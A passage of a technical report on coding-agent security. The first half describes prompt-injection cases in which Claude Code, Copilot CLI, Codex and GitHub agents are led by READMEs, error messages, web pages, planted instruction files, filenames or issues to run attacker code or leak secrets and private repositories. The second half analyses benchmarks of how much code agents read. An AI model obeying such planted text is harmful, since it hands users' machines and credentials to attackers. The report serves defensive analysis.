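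For most teams, limiting what credentials can do and how long they last is probably the better first step, since it also protects against thieves, careless colleagues and agents that ignore their limits. If a service offers only one all-powerful token, customers have to wait for the service to change that. Until then, keeping the token out of the agent's reach may be the only protection they can set up themselves.

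## Instructions hidden in files: the 0DIN repository demonstration

Nobody deliberately misdirected the agents at PocketOS and NordLayer, but anyone who can get an agent to read their text may be able to steer it, even if the text looks ordinary. On 25 June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI, published a demonstration in which Claude Code gave an attacker control of a developer's machine while fixing a setup error.

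### A repository that looked clean

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who gives Claude Code a link to an unfamiliar project and asks it to get the project running. Claude Code follows the normal installation steps in the setup notes. When it tries to use the program, it gets an error message with a setup command to run first. It runs the command, which starts a script that fetches a value from the internet and executes it. The attacker controls that value and so gets a command line on the developer's machine.

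Neither the notes nor the error message included an instruction for Claude Code to ignore its user, and both could appear in a legitimate project. The developer saw only two routine status lines.

Claude Code was running under the developer's account, so the attacker could open whatever the developer could. Hall and Engelbrecht list keys for Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and GitHub among the secrets at risk, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* adds the developer's code and documents. The attacker could also install a backdoor before disconnecting. By linking to the project in a job advert or a tutorial, an attacker could reach everyone who opened it with Claude Code.

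The repository contained a script that runs whatever it downloads, which a careful reviewer would have objected to. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* is therefore a little generous in describing the repository as free of malicious instructions and code. The final command was stored elsewhere, so nobody could find it by searching the files. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would also have lost control of the machine. The agent makes this more likely because it treats the error as a routine obstacle and applies the fix without considering who wrote it. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

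Reading less would not have prevented the attack, because the task required the setup notes and the error message appeared without the agent opening any file. Inspecting the script before running it might have helped, but Claude Code would have had to read more. Hall and Engelbrecht similarly recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script fetches. The needed set is therefore larger for installing a stranger's project safely than for merely installing it.

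### Copilot CLI and the password file

In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported a more direct theft, using GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the test, in which the user told Copilot to read a single web page. Copilot was in autopilot mode, so it carried out steps without asking. The page contained instructions that Adversa had disguised to get past safety filters. Copilot followed them, and 28 seconds later the contents of a .env.prod file, the .env file for the live system, arrived on the attacker's server. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

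One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. Heaton does not give the number of attempts, and if it was small, the refusals are weak evidence. A model that refuses ten times out of ten could still have a true compliance rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Knowing that models differ is still useful, but users may be unable to act on it. When they leave model selection on Auto, Adversa says, the user "does not choose, and does not see" which model they get.

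GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, saying that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That decision has some basis in GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot, which class everything the agent reads as untrusted input and exclude reports that an issue merely influences what the agent does within its own repository. For the version of the agent that proposes code changes, a report about its output qualifies if the changes reach a protected branch without the required human review. GitHub expects strangers to steer the agent sometimes and relies on a later check to contain the result.

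In autopilot mode the user has given up that check, so GitHub can fairly assign the user part of the blame. But a user who asks an agent to read a page has not asked it to send a password file to a stranger, and it is hard to see how they would have guessed that reading the page might lead to that. GitHub's documentation lists human oversight and review of outputs among the principles its AI features share, but neither was present in the 28 seconds.

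### Where hostile text gets in

Adversa AI's *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks* lists repository files, issues, fetched web pages and responses from connected tools as untrusted content that reaches the model. An issue is a bug report or request on a project's page, and anyone can post one in a public project. The table below covers the main routes by which untrusted content reaches coding agents in general.

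| Where the text is | How it reaches the model | Would reading less keep it out? |
|---|---|---|
| README | The agent opens it to learn what the project does | Rarely |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | The harness loads them automatically | No |
| Skill files (instructions for one kind of task) | The agent loads one when the task seems to match | Sometimes |
| Comments in source code | They come with the code around them | Only if the task doesn't need that code |
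| File names | A folder listing prints them | Rarely |
| Command output, including errors | The harness adds it to the context after each command | Rarely |
| Issues | A user or an automated workflow passes them to the agent | Not if the task is to handle the issue |
| Web pages | The agent fetches them | Often |

Instruction files are attractive to attackers because agents are supposed to obey them. rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* reports a November 2026 finding by Forever Security that a web page can save such a file to the user's downloads folder without a click. Codex obeyed the planted file in over 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half. These rates and Adversa's come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the tools, but they are high enough that users can't count on an agent to refuse.

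Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* documents a 2025 case in which a file's name contained the injected instructions. A deny rule that stops the agent from opening a file does not help if a folder listing still shows the file's name.

Some attacks don't have to get past the model. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven command-line coding agents. Git lets a repository's local settings name a command, and the agents triggered that command when they checked the project's state at startup. It ran before the model had read anything, under the user's account, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code it ran before the user had answered whether to trust the folder, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in.

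Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations by security researchers, many of them at companies that sell protection, but real attackers have started to use the same places. In the first of his two articles, Heaton describes a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages and stole cloud keys from developers' machines. It also left settings that ran it again whenever the developer opened a project or started a session with a coding agent.

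### Does reading less lower the risk?

If hostile text can be in any file, an agent that opens fewer files should meet less of it. The argument is easy to put in numbers. Suppose each untrusted file has a probability *r* of carrying an attack that succeeds, independently of the other files. The chance that one file does no harm is then 1 − *r*, and the chance that *k* files all do no harm is (1 − *r*)^*k*. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore

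1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

With *r* = 0.001, this comes to about 1% for 10 files and about 18% for 200. This value of *r* is illustrative, not measured. When the risk is small, it is roughly proportional to the number of untrusted files read, so an agent that reads half as many runs about half the risk.

*r* is the chance that a file is hostile multiplied by the chance that the agent obeys it. If the agent obeys half the time, as the weakest model did in Adversa's test, then *r* = 0.001 means that one file in 500 is hostile. A model that obeyed 5% of the time would lower *r* to 0.0001, and the risk over 200 files would fall from 18% to 2%. Keeping the weaker model but reading only 10 files would lower the risk slightly further, to about 1%.

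The formula also counts only untrusted files. An agent could read 200 files written by the developer's colleagues and be safer than if it had read one page from a stranger. A team using this argument should therefore worry less about the total number of files and more about dependencies, web pages and other text from outsiders. The risk also accumulates across tasks. An agent that reads ten new untrusted files per task will have read 200 after twenty tasks, with the same 18% risk. Reading less is still useful because it slows this accumulation, though it doesn't stop it.

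### When the attacker chooses the file

An attacker who can change one file in a project will pick one that the agent is sure to open. The assumption that each file carries its own independent risk therefore fails, although it would be reasonable if hostile text were scattered at random. If the hostile file is the README and the agent obeys it half the time, the risk is 50% whether the agent reads only that file or 199 others as well.

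*YOLO is Russian Roulette* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes a test of almost exactly this. The repository contained only a README, and the user asked only for a summary of the repository. Codex with GPT-5.5 and GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.8, both in a mode that runs commands without asking the user, downloaded and ran code from a remote server without inspecting it. Because the README was the only file, no agent could have summarised the repository by reading less.

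Attackers can also put instructions in the code that the agent is asked to work on. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on agents asked to check a library for security problems, with the instructions spread through the library's source code. The attack led Claude Code and Codex to run the attacker's code, and it needed no instruction files, skill files or special settings. Both agents were running in modes where automated checks, rather than the user, approve actions. A security review has to cover the source code, so the agent can't be told to avoid it.

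The risks from each file are also not independent when all the files come from one source. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a library has a hostile maintainer who puts a working attack in every file, and otherwise all its files are safe. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.1% whether the agent reads ten of the library's files or 200. This total risk is much lower than the formula gives, but reading fewer files doesn't reduce it further. The useful precaution is to decide whether to trust the library before the agent opens any of its files.

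Reading less protects the agent from hostile text it would have come across by accident, such as an old issue or a comment in an unrelated dependency. It does very little against an attacker who knows what the agent has to read. A model that obeys hostile instructions less often still helps, but a patient attacker can try again with different wording. Limiting what the agent can reach, change or send once it has obeyed is more dependable.

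### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if, in the same session, the agent can access private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send data somewhere the attacker can see. Willison, who looked through Grok Build's source code, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

GitLost, a flaw that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, shows the three together. GitHub offers agents that respond automatically to events in a repository. Levi explains in *GitLost* that an attacker with no login to the organisation could post an issue in one of its public repositories and get an agent to pull data from its private ones. Cross (2026) reports in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that the agents Noma attacked had read access across the whole organisation and posted what they found as public comments.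 Cross adds that nobody has confirmed any use of the flaw outside Noma's tests.

If the organisation had removed any one of the three, the theft would have failed. An agent with access only to the public repository would have had nothing secret to post, even if the issue misled it. An agent that handled only issues from employees would not have read the attacker's text. And if a person had needed to approve each comment, they would probably have kept the private data from being posted.

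An attacker needs all three parts to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents theft for as long as it stays removed. Developers give agents private code every day, but an attacker can't use that access if their text never reaches the agent. An agent that reads hostile web pages on a machine with no private data can waste its owner's time or produce bad code, but it has no secrets to leak. Reducing the number of files from 200 to 10 only makes theft less likely.

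Ordinary programming involves all three. An agent fixing a bug in a private product may read a customer's report of it, open the company's code and download a package to test the fix. Copilot CLI also needed only ordinary things: a web page, a password file in the same project and a network connection.

It can also be hard to recognise how data could leak, because it may leave through a site the company allows. In GitLost, the private data went into a comment on GitHub, where the attacker could read it, so blocking every other website would not have prevented the leak. Limits on where an agent can send data therefore have to consider who can see the destination as well as which company runs it.

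The three-part condition applies only to theft. To do damage, an attacker needs only untrusted text and an agent that can change something. Cline, a coding agent that millions of developers use, had an automated workflow in which a Claude-based agent sorted incoming issues. Khan found in *Clinejection* that between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have used that workflow to take over Cline's official releases and send malware to its users. The attacker would have used the credentials for nightly test releases, which gave the same access as the credentials for official releases. PocketOS also had a token with overly broad permissions, but in Cline's case a stranger could trigger the agent.

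### Limiting the damage

In the 0DIN case, it would have been better to install the unfamiliar project on a temporary virtual machine with no credentials and no connection to the company's other systems. The attacker would still have got a command line, but would have found little on the machine except the project they had supplied. For everyday work, Heaton recommends keeping production passwords off developers' machines altogether. If the developer in Adversa's test had done this, there would have been no .env.prod file to send.

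Agents that run in the cloud also need restricted access. OpenAI's Codex Cloud can connect to a company's private network through Tailscale, a tool for linking machines. Tailscale warns that, by default, Codex could then reach nearly everything on that network, and it advises companies to give the agent its own identity and access rules. Otherwise, the agent inherits the access of whoever created its key.

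Approval prompts are a weaker limit, though Heaton sensibly advises keeping them on when an agent reads material from strangers. A prompt would have given Copilot's user a chance to notice that a password file was being sent to an unknown address. It would have helped the developer in the 0DIN demonstration less, because the setup command looked harmless and the developer would very likely have approved it.

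Something outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a model that has accepted an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to enforce a rule against them. The injection trials of CapScope, a system that checks an agent's permissions outside the model, provide evidence of how well this works. The limits also have to cover the harness. In the flaws that Manifold found, the harness launched the attacker's command outside the sandbox, so even a perfectly configured sandbox would not have protected the developer.

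## ContextBench: comparing what agents read with what they needed

Any file an agent reads can contain a secret or an attacker's instructions, so it is useful to know how much of what agents read is unnecessary. Measuring this requires an estimate of the code each task needs. *ContextBench* (February 2026) provides this estimate, called gold context, for 1,136 programming tasks from 66 repositories. Gold context is the code that human annotators judged necessary and sufficient for the task.

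### How the annotators chose the gold context

ContextBench takes its tasks from four existing benchmarks. Each task includes a real bug report or feature request, the patch (the set of edits) that resolved it, and tests to check a solution. The team started with 4,497 tasks, removed duplicates and favoured hard tasks, meaning those that few agents had solved or that needed edits in many scattered places.

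For each task, an annotator started from the correct patch, traced the functions that the edited code calls, the classes it builds on and the data that passes through it, and marked the lines someone would need in order to make the change. In the date-parsing example, they would start at the corrected line in the parser, follow the dates to the report generator that relies on their order, and leave out the currency module. Annotating a task took about 40 minutes on average.

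The team then tested whether the marked code was sufficient by giving GPT-5 only that code from the repository and having it attempt a patch five times. If at least one patch passed the official tests, a second annotator removed anything that looked redundant, and the two annotators agreed on a final version. If all five failed, two more annotators, one after the other, traced the code again from scratch, and the three reconciled their versions. So for some of the hardest tasks, the gold context may rest on agreement between annotators rather than on a working patch.

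Requiring only one success in five attempts is a lenient test. If the marked code lacks something important and GPT-5 guesses it correctly 20% of the time, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of passing at least once. The repositories are also public, so the model may remember a fix from its training data. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a useful control for this problem in *VulContextBench*, on the different task of deciding whether a code change introduces a security flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27% of samples when it saw only the change, and in 75% when it also saw the gold context. The gold context clearly helped, but without the control, the full 75% would have been attributed to it.

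The average gold context in *ContextBench* has about 460 lines across four files. Fixing an ordinary bug probably requires less context, because *ContextBench* excluded tasks that an agent could solve with a small amount of easily found code.

### Recall, precision and F1

Let *R* be the set of lines an agent read and *G* the gold context. Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent read, and precision is the share of its reading that was in the gold context:

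recall = |*R* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

precision = |*R* ∩ *G*| / |*R*|

In the running example, the agent read 1,500 lines, including 240 of the 300 it needed. Its recall is 240/300 = 0.80 and its precision is 240/1,500 = 0.16.

Either number is easy to raise at the expense of the other. An agent that reads all 2,000 files has a recall of 1, but if the files average 150 lines, its precision is 300/300,000 = 0.001. An agent that reads a single needed line has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.003. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

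F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the running example, this gives 2 × 0.16 × 0.80 / 0.96, or about 0.27. An ordinary average would give 0.48, which is too high for an agent that didn't need 84% of what it read.

The same formulas work for whole files and for blocks, which are definitions such as functions and classes. Suppose the 60 lines the agent missed are all in the report generator's file, which it never opened. It read ten files, including two of the three it needed, so its file-level recall is 0.67 and its precision is 0.20. Line-level scores are the most informative about disclosure, because a file-level score is the same whether an agent prints one function or the entire 5,000-line file that contains it.

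### Five agents with the same model

The team ran five coding agents, all using GPT-5, on a subset of 500 tasks. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, explores with ordinary shell commands. Agentless follows fixed stages and finds code by its similarity to the issue. SWE-agent and OpenHands have special tools for moving through files, and Prometheus searches a graph of how the parts of the repository connect.

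| Agent | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| OpenHands | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 0.490 |
| SWE-agent | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.208 | 0.490 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 0.472 |
| Agentless | 0.461 | 0.318 | 0.376 | 0.452 |

These scores are averages over tasks, so the F1 column is normally lower than the F1 formula gives for the average recall and precision. Agentless is the exception, since its 0.376 matches the formula exactly. With averaged scores, that could happen only if its ratio of precision to recall were the same in every task. Its F1 was therefore probably calculated differently, and its lead in F1 should not count for much.

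Prometheus, the least precise agent, solved the most tasks (256 of 500), and mini-SWE-agent, the most precise, solved the fewest (236). This is weak evidence that reading surplus code helps, because each solve rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, as large as the gap between them. The agents also differ in much more than how much they read. Prometheus may do well because of its graph, with the surplus only a side effect.

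The table also does not show what would happen if Prometheus had to read less, since no limit was placed on what the agents could read. It does show that an imprecise agent can still compete with the others, so developers who judge agents only by tasks solved have little reason to care about precision.

A team with sensitive code might choose differently. At a precision of *p*, an agent reads (1 − *p*)/*p* surplus lines for every gold line, which is about 4.1 for Prometheus and 2.3 for mini-SWE-agent. Reading fewer surplus lines could justify solving 20 fewer tasks in 500 when a private repository is full of customer data, but it wouldn't for an open-source library.

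When the team kept mini-SWE-agent and changed the model, higher precision again went with fewer solved tasks, with one exception:

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.472 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.364 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same recall as GPT-5, but it was more precise and solved more tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro got its high precision by covering less than a third of the gold context, and an agent that reads little because it stops searching early is not a good model for minimization.

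Newer models have superseded all four, so the shares of tasks solved are out of date. But newer models still read more than they need, as results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show.

### Code the agents opened and code they listed

The precision scores above are probably too high, because they do not count everything the agents opened. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it had used to write it, and *ContextBench* scored that list. Anything an agent opened but left off the list had still entered its context.

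The team also logged what the models opened at each step and calculated the usage drop, which is the share of the gold code a model opened that it then did not list. If the agent in the running example opened 240 needed lines and listed 180 of them, its usage drop would be 25%. The measured drop was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and just over 43% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2.

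ContextBench interprets this as evidence that the models found relevant code and then failed to use it, and attributes some failed repairs to this. That may be right, but a list written afterwards is an imperfect record of what influenced a patch, because a model could rely on a function without listing it.

Li and colleagues scored both sets for seven newer models, all running in mini-SWE-agent. These are the block-level results for three of them:

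| Model | Recall, opened | Precision, opened | Recall, listed | Precision, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.731 | 0.157 | 0.362 | 0.477 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.808 | 0.208 | 0.336 | 0.531 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.924 | 0.123 | 0.355 | 0.481 |

GPT-5.5's list makes its reading look three times as precise as it was. The models were reviewing a change for security flaws, which may require wider reading than a repair, so the exact numbers may not apply to repairs. Li and colleagues call the low precision "expected rather than a failure", because an agent can't know in advance which files will matter.

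### Inferring the needed code from successful repairs

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the needed code from what successful agents read. It covers 848 issues in 203 projects, and strong models had repaired each issue successfully at least twice. The core regions are mainly the lines that every successful run read. If one run read lines 40–80 of a file and another read lines 60–100, lines 60–80 go into the core. A model then proposed a few additions, and the researchers checked the result by hand. Lines that only some of the successful runs read are optional.

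The core averages 1,578 lines, more than three times the average gold context in *ContextBench*. The two benchmarks share some sources but have different tasks, and the way the core is built probably explains part of the gap. Agents tend to open code in large chunks, and when every run opens the same chunk, all of it can end up in the core, including lines the agents didn't need. Even so, the core is under 1% of the average repository's 180,000 lines of non-test code.

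Zhang and colleagues asked each agent for the five regions it considered most relevant to the issue, and scored those regions on several measures. One measure, context efficiency, is the share of returned lines that are in the core or optional regions. Suppose the core in the running example is the 300 needed lines, and other successful runs also read 660 of the agent's 1,260 surplus lines. If the agent returned everything it read, its efficiency would be (240 + 660)/1,500 = 0.60, while its precision would still be 0.16. The agent gets credit for checking the currency module if another successful agent checked it too. Claude Code scored 0.83 and Codex 0.76, but these scores cover only the five regions each agent chose to return.

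They also tested whether the returned code was enough for a repair. For 150 issues, they hid every file the agent had not selected, blanked out the unselected lines in the remaining files, and had a fixed repair agent write a patch. A patch counted as successful if it passed the original tests.

| Code visible to the repair agent | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Core regions | 59.7% |
| Regions chosen by Codex | 50.3% |
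| Regions chosen by Claude Code | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 4.7% |

*CORE-Bench* (2026) includes a similar check that limits an agent to an approved list of files, once with only the code to be edited and once with supporting code too.

This kind of check is more informative about minimization than the scores for unrestricted agents, because the repair agent could not read anything else. Claude Code's regions contained on average only 15% of the core lines, yet they supported four-fifths as many repairs as the full core. Much of the core was evidently unnecessary for many repairs. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* therefore overstates the core's importance when it describes it as the lines that actually matter.

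Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between context efficiency and issues resolved. But much of that correlation comes from including random selection and keyword search, which did badly on both measures. The correlation is only about 0.3 when calculated from the published averages for the nine agents alone. AweAgent tied with Claude Code for the second-highest efficiency of the nine but supported the fewest repairs. Efficiency is therefore useful for distinguishing agents from keyword search but is little help in choosing between agents.

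A further experiment compared the harm from missing code with the harm from surplus code. On easier issues, repairs mostly failed when the repair agent could see half the core regions or fewer, and the success rate rose sharply between half and three-quarters. Once three-quarters were visible, filling the rest of the space with random code from elsewhere made little difference. With no core regions visible, random code lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. On harder issues, changing the visible code had much less effect.

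The Decoder concludes that agents should filter less and read more. That is sensible advice if only success matters, because extra lines usually don't ruin a repair but a missing one can. But the experiment used public projects, where the extra lines were harmless to disclose, so it could not measure the harm of reading a production password.

### Agents that miss every needed file

Agents also read too little, sometimes in the same session where they read too much. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) logged what agents opened in 287 cases from real development work. The agents had to find the tests related to a change, the extra files needed to answer a reviewer's comment, or the source of a test failure. Codex opened none of the needed files in 27% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29% with GPT-5.5. A simpler agent with GPT-5.4-mini opened none of them in 35%.

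These rates may overstate the problem, because Qin and Xie did not label every file that could have helped. An agent that found the answer in an unlabelled file would count as having missed. The agents also did not write patches, so the misses can't be linked to failed repairs.

In a small trial with 45 cases, Qin and Xie gave Codex random files before it began exploring, none of which it needed. It then opened a needed file in 73% of cases, compared with 51% when it started with no files, and made more than twice as many tool calls. Each case was run only once, so this is only suggestive, but Codex seems to have often stopped looking too soon. Simply telling it to read less might have made that worse.

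Qin and Xie also measured how much of a needed file is relevant. The median file had 515 lines, and the median evidence they labelled in a file was 27 lines, or 4.7% of it. An agent that opens only the right file and reads all of it would therefore typically have a line precision of about 0.05. This means that permission to read even the right file usually exposes far more than the task needs.

### What these scores miss

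A gold context is one sufficient set of code, and there may be others. *ContextBench* does not claim that its gold contexts are the smallest possible, and it considers finding the smallest generally intractable in a large repository. To check how much the choice of patch matters, it traced the code separately for each patch in 82 tasks with alternative correct patches. The overlap between contexts, measured as the lines in both divided by the lines in either, averaged 0.95.

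That is reassuring about small variations, but the alternative patches were semantically equivalent, so they probably made the same repair in much the same place. Suppose the gold context for the date bug assumes a fix in the parser, and an agent correctly fixes the import routine instead. If it reads 280 lines, all necessary for its own fix, and only 40 are in the gold context, its precision is 0.14. A fairer score would compare the lines the agent read with every known sufficient set and use the best match.

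Precision also drops when an agent checks a possible cause, such as the currency module, that the annotators could skip because they knew the correct patch. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) separates finding the place to edit from making the edit, and gold context is mainly suited to the second.

The extreme case is a bug report whose cause is outside the repository. Qin and Xie collected 50 such reports, which the maintainers traced to another project's library, an outside service or a user's mistake. No file in the repository contained the answer, so reading any of them would give a precision of zero. An agent that read a few files and correctly reported that there was nothing to fix would still have succeeded.

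The most serious omission for privacy is that the score counts every line equally, however sensitive it is. If the agent in the running example also reads five lines of production passwords, its precision falls from 0.160 to 0.159. If it reads 500 more lines of a published library, which is harmless, its precision falls much further, to 0.12.

Some disclosures do not affect the scores, because Zhang and colleagues discard reads outside the repository and terminal output they can't match to lines in a file. An assistant that printed every environment variable on the machine, as in NordLayer's case, would not lose points for it.

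### A fuller record of the footprint

To judge an agent's context footprint, a team would need to record at least six things for each task. The table gives invented values for the date-parsing example, assuming 40 bytes per line and one 150-line file per step.

| Component | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable files | Everything the agent could open, inside and outside the repository | 2,000 in the repository and 30,000 elsewhere |
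| Lines read | Different lines that entered the context, and how many were in a known needed set | 1,500, of which 240 needed |
| Secrets read | Credentials that entered the context from files, commands or variables | One test database password |
| Untrusted text read | Lines that an outsider could have written | 200, from a public date library |
| Bytes sent | All data that left the machine, by destination | 330 KB of file text, all to the model's provider |
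| Bytes retained | What remains afterwards, where and for how long | 60 KB with the provider and 60 KB on disk, for 30 days each |

The harness can log the lines read, but it isn't reliable for everything else. Measuring the bytes sent requires a traffic capture like the one that exposed Grok Build's uploads. Customers mostly have to take a provider's word for what its servers retain. A scanner's count of secrets is only a minimum, and planting fake secrets before a test run gives a firmer answer for that run.

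An agent can also send more bytes without reading any new code. In the *ContextBench* logs, an average of 71% of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 read at each step after the first was code it had already seen. These repeats are one reason context-pruning tools can save tokens.

Combining the six entries into one score would be a mistake, because the weights would depend on the project. Suppose one agent reads 1,500 lines of ordinary code written by the company's own developers, and another reads 400 lines that include a production password and a stranger's bug report. The second agent has the smaller read set and might well have higher precision. The first is clearly safer for a company whose agents can reach the internet, but the second might be preferable on a machine with no network access and no real credentials.

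The record should also note whether the agent completed the task, because an agent that does nothing has the smallest footprint. It should give each secret's type and location but not its value. Otherwise the log will contain passwords, like the settings files that Apiiro found on GitHub.

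## How little code is enough, and which tools can find it

The agents in *ContextBench* read roughly two to four surplus lines for every line of gold context, but that does not show whether they needed the surplus. Testing that requires controlling what the model sees. Sam-Bodden did this by separating finding the code to change from changing it, two jobs that agents normally do together.

### Seventy repairs with the right files supplied

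The repair tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Sam-Bodden used all 71 issues whose accepted patch changes at least two files, except one whose accepted patch failed the tests. For each of the remaining 70, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the issue and the files that the accepted patch changed, so it never had to search. It had one attempt at the repair, with up to two retries if its edits did not match the existing code, and it could not run tests.

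Only the amount of code shown from those files varied. In one version, the model saw the whole files. In another, it saw only the relevant units, mainly the functions that the accepted patch edits, along with any code outside functions. A third added an outline of everything else, with class skeletons and function signatures (a function's name and inputs without its code).

| What the model saw | Repairs solved | Average context tokens | Context tokens per solved repair |
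|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Relevant units, with the rest in outline | 23 of 70 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Relevant units only | 25 of 70 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The last column is the total number of context tokens divided by the number of repairs solved, so it includes the tokens used in failed attempts. The solve rates are low partly because the model, unlike a working agent, could not test its patch and try again.

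Before collecting any data, Sam-Bodden recorded a prediction that the outlines would help, but they did not. In a follow-up, 26 repairs were solved with an added sketch of which functions call which, compared with 23 without it, a difference that is also too small to count.

### Why six extra repairs are weak evidence

The model solved six more repairs with the relevant units than with whole files, which might suggest that the surplus code was harmful. That difference comes from only eight of the 70 repairs. The model solved seven of those only when given the relevant units and one only when given whole files. Of the other 62, it solved 18 with either version and failed 44 with both.

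If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least seven heads in eight tosses is (8 + 1)/2⁸, or 9/256. A result just as lopsided in the other direction would have been equally surprising, so the test doubles this:

*p* = 2 × 9/256 ≈ 0.07

If the amount of code made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%, and Sam-Bodden does not claim that the short version is better.

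The model's results also vary between identical runs. Sam-Bodden reran the short version with the same prompts at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make a model always pick the most likely next token. The second run produced 23 successful repairs instead of 25. Four repairs that had succeeded now failed, and two that had failed now succeeded, so 6 of the 70 outcomes (about 9%) changed. The results with whole files and with relevant units differed on eight outcomes, just two more than the identical runs did.

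The short version also helped the model by showing where to edit, because Sam-Bodden selected its units by looking at the accepted patch. In the date-parsing example, a model that receives only the faulty function can tell that the fault is probably there, while one that receives the whole file, with nothing marked, still has to find it. Some of the six extra repairs may be due to this hint. The comparison between the two short versions avoids this problem, because both contain the same units and so give the same hint.

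The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that removing nearly three-quarters of the text does no visible harm once the place to edit is known. But the selection relied on the finished patch, which nobody has at the start of a task.

### Summaries lose what editing needs

An agent can also read less by reading descriptions of the code instead of the code itself. A team worried about disclosure might use a small model on its own machine to summarise each file, then send only the summaries to a remote model. Sam-Bodden's other experiment suggests this would work badly for editing.

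The experiment used 15 classes from three Python projects, with three questions about how each class behaves. The questions came from the classes' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them from either the source code or a shorter substitute, without access to the tests, and a model from another company graded the answers.

| What the model read | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 27 of 45 | 1,124 |
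| Signatures and documentation comments | 6 of 45 | 212 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 165 |
| Summary by a small model (3 billion parameters) | 4 of 45 | 180 |

The model never answered a question correctly from a summary after failing it with the source. The stronger summariser did no better than the small one, so the problem is probably the format. The summaries had a limit of 180 tokens. Longer ones might keep more of what matters but would save fewer tokens.

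A summary fails here because paraphrasing tends to remove exact details that selecting lines would keep. For example, "reads the date from an invoice" correctly describes the faulty parser but is useless to someone who needs to know whether the day or the month comes first. The same problem affects harnesses in which a subagent explores and reports back. The main agent will probably have to open the source before it edits, so the summary adds reading without replacing the code.

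### Searching for a context that cannot shrink

Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, measured how much supporting code a repair needs by removing pieces until the repair failed. Let *C* be the code that a search retrieved for a bug. A subset *S* of *C* is sufficient if a model that receives the issue, the suspected place to edit and *S* can write a patch that passes the tests. It is minimal if removing any single piece makes it insufficient:

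for every piece *e* in *S*, the set *S* without *e* is not sufficient

A minimal set in this sense may not be the smallest, because a repair can have several minimal sets of different lengths. Finding the smallest set for certain would mean testing every subset. Fifty pieces have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁵, and each test requires a model to write patches and a computer to run them.

Jia and colleagues therefore searched in two stages. They first combined and altered candidate subsets until the model produced a working patch from one of them. They then tried removing whole files from that subset, then functions, then blocks of lines, and kept each removal if the model could still produce a working patch. Because a model's output varies, they generated several patches for each subset and required at least half to pass.

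Jia and colleagues found a sufficient set for 3,157 of the 10,000 bugs they started with. For these bugs, the search had retrieved an average of 49.6 pieces of code, of which only 4.15 were needed. The needed share was above 11% when the search retrieved 20 pieces or fewer and under 2% when it retrieved more than 200, so wider searches mostly added code that wasn't needed. These averages probably make minimization look a little more effective than it is, because the bugs without a known sufficient set may well be those that need the most code.

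Jia and colleagues trained SWEzze, a small model that predicts which pieces to keep without running any tests, on the 3,157 examples. They evaluated it on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agentless, which finds code in fixed stages, located the place to edit and retrieved the supporting code, and three models wrote the patches.

| Supporting code | Solved by GPT-5.2 | Solved by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Solved by Qwen3-Coder-Next |
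|---|---|---|---|
| Everything retrieved | 266 | 239 | 200 |
| None | 262 | 231 | 193 |
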